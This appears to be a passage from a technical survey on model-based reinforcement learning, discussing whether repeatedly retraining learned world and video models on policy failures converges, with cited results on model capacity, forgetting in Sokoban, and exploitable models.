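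If the model is too small to represent the whole environment, retraining can also replace one error with another. Suppose the model can represent either of two walls but not both. It omits the first wall, and the agent runs into it. Retraining adds that wall but removes the second, so the next policy runs into the second wall. As data from both accumulate, no available model fits them well, and in that case Ross and Bagnell's guarantee does not ensure a good policy. Even when a good model exists, their guarantee covers the best policy from all rounds, or a random choice among them, but not necessarily the last one.

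Large neural networks can represent far more, but retraining may damage predictions that were correct. In the puzzle game Sokoban, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that 100,000 labels on randomly chosen questions raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043. When questions were chosen by uncertainty, the error fell to 0.026. Guo and colleagues guard against such forgetting by mixing the original robot data into every round of training.

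Video models have been corrected too few times to establish whether repeated correction converges. Guo and colleagues updated theirs twice, and Jiang and colleagues once. After each update, the policy keeps optimising against the new model, which is almost certainly still exploitable unless it is equivalent to the real environment. Further rounds can make the remaining reversals smaller or harder to reach, but measuring this would require testing each round's policies in both the model and the real environment.
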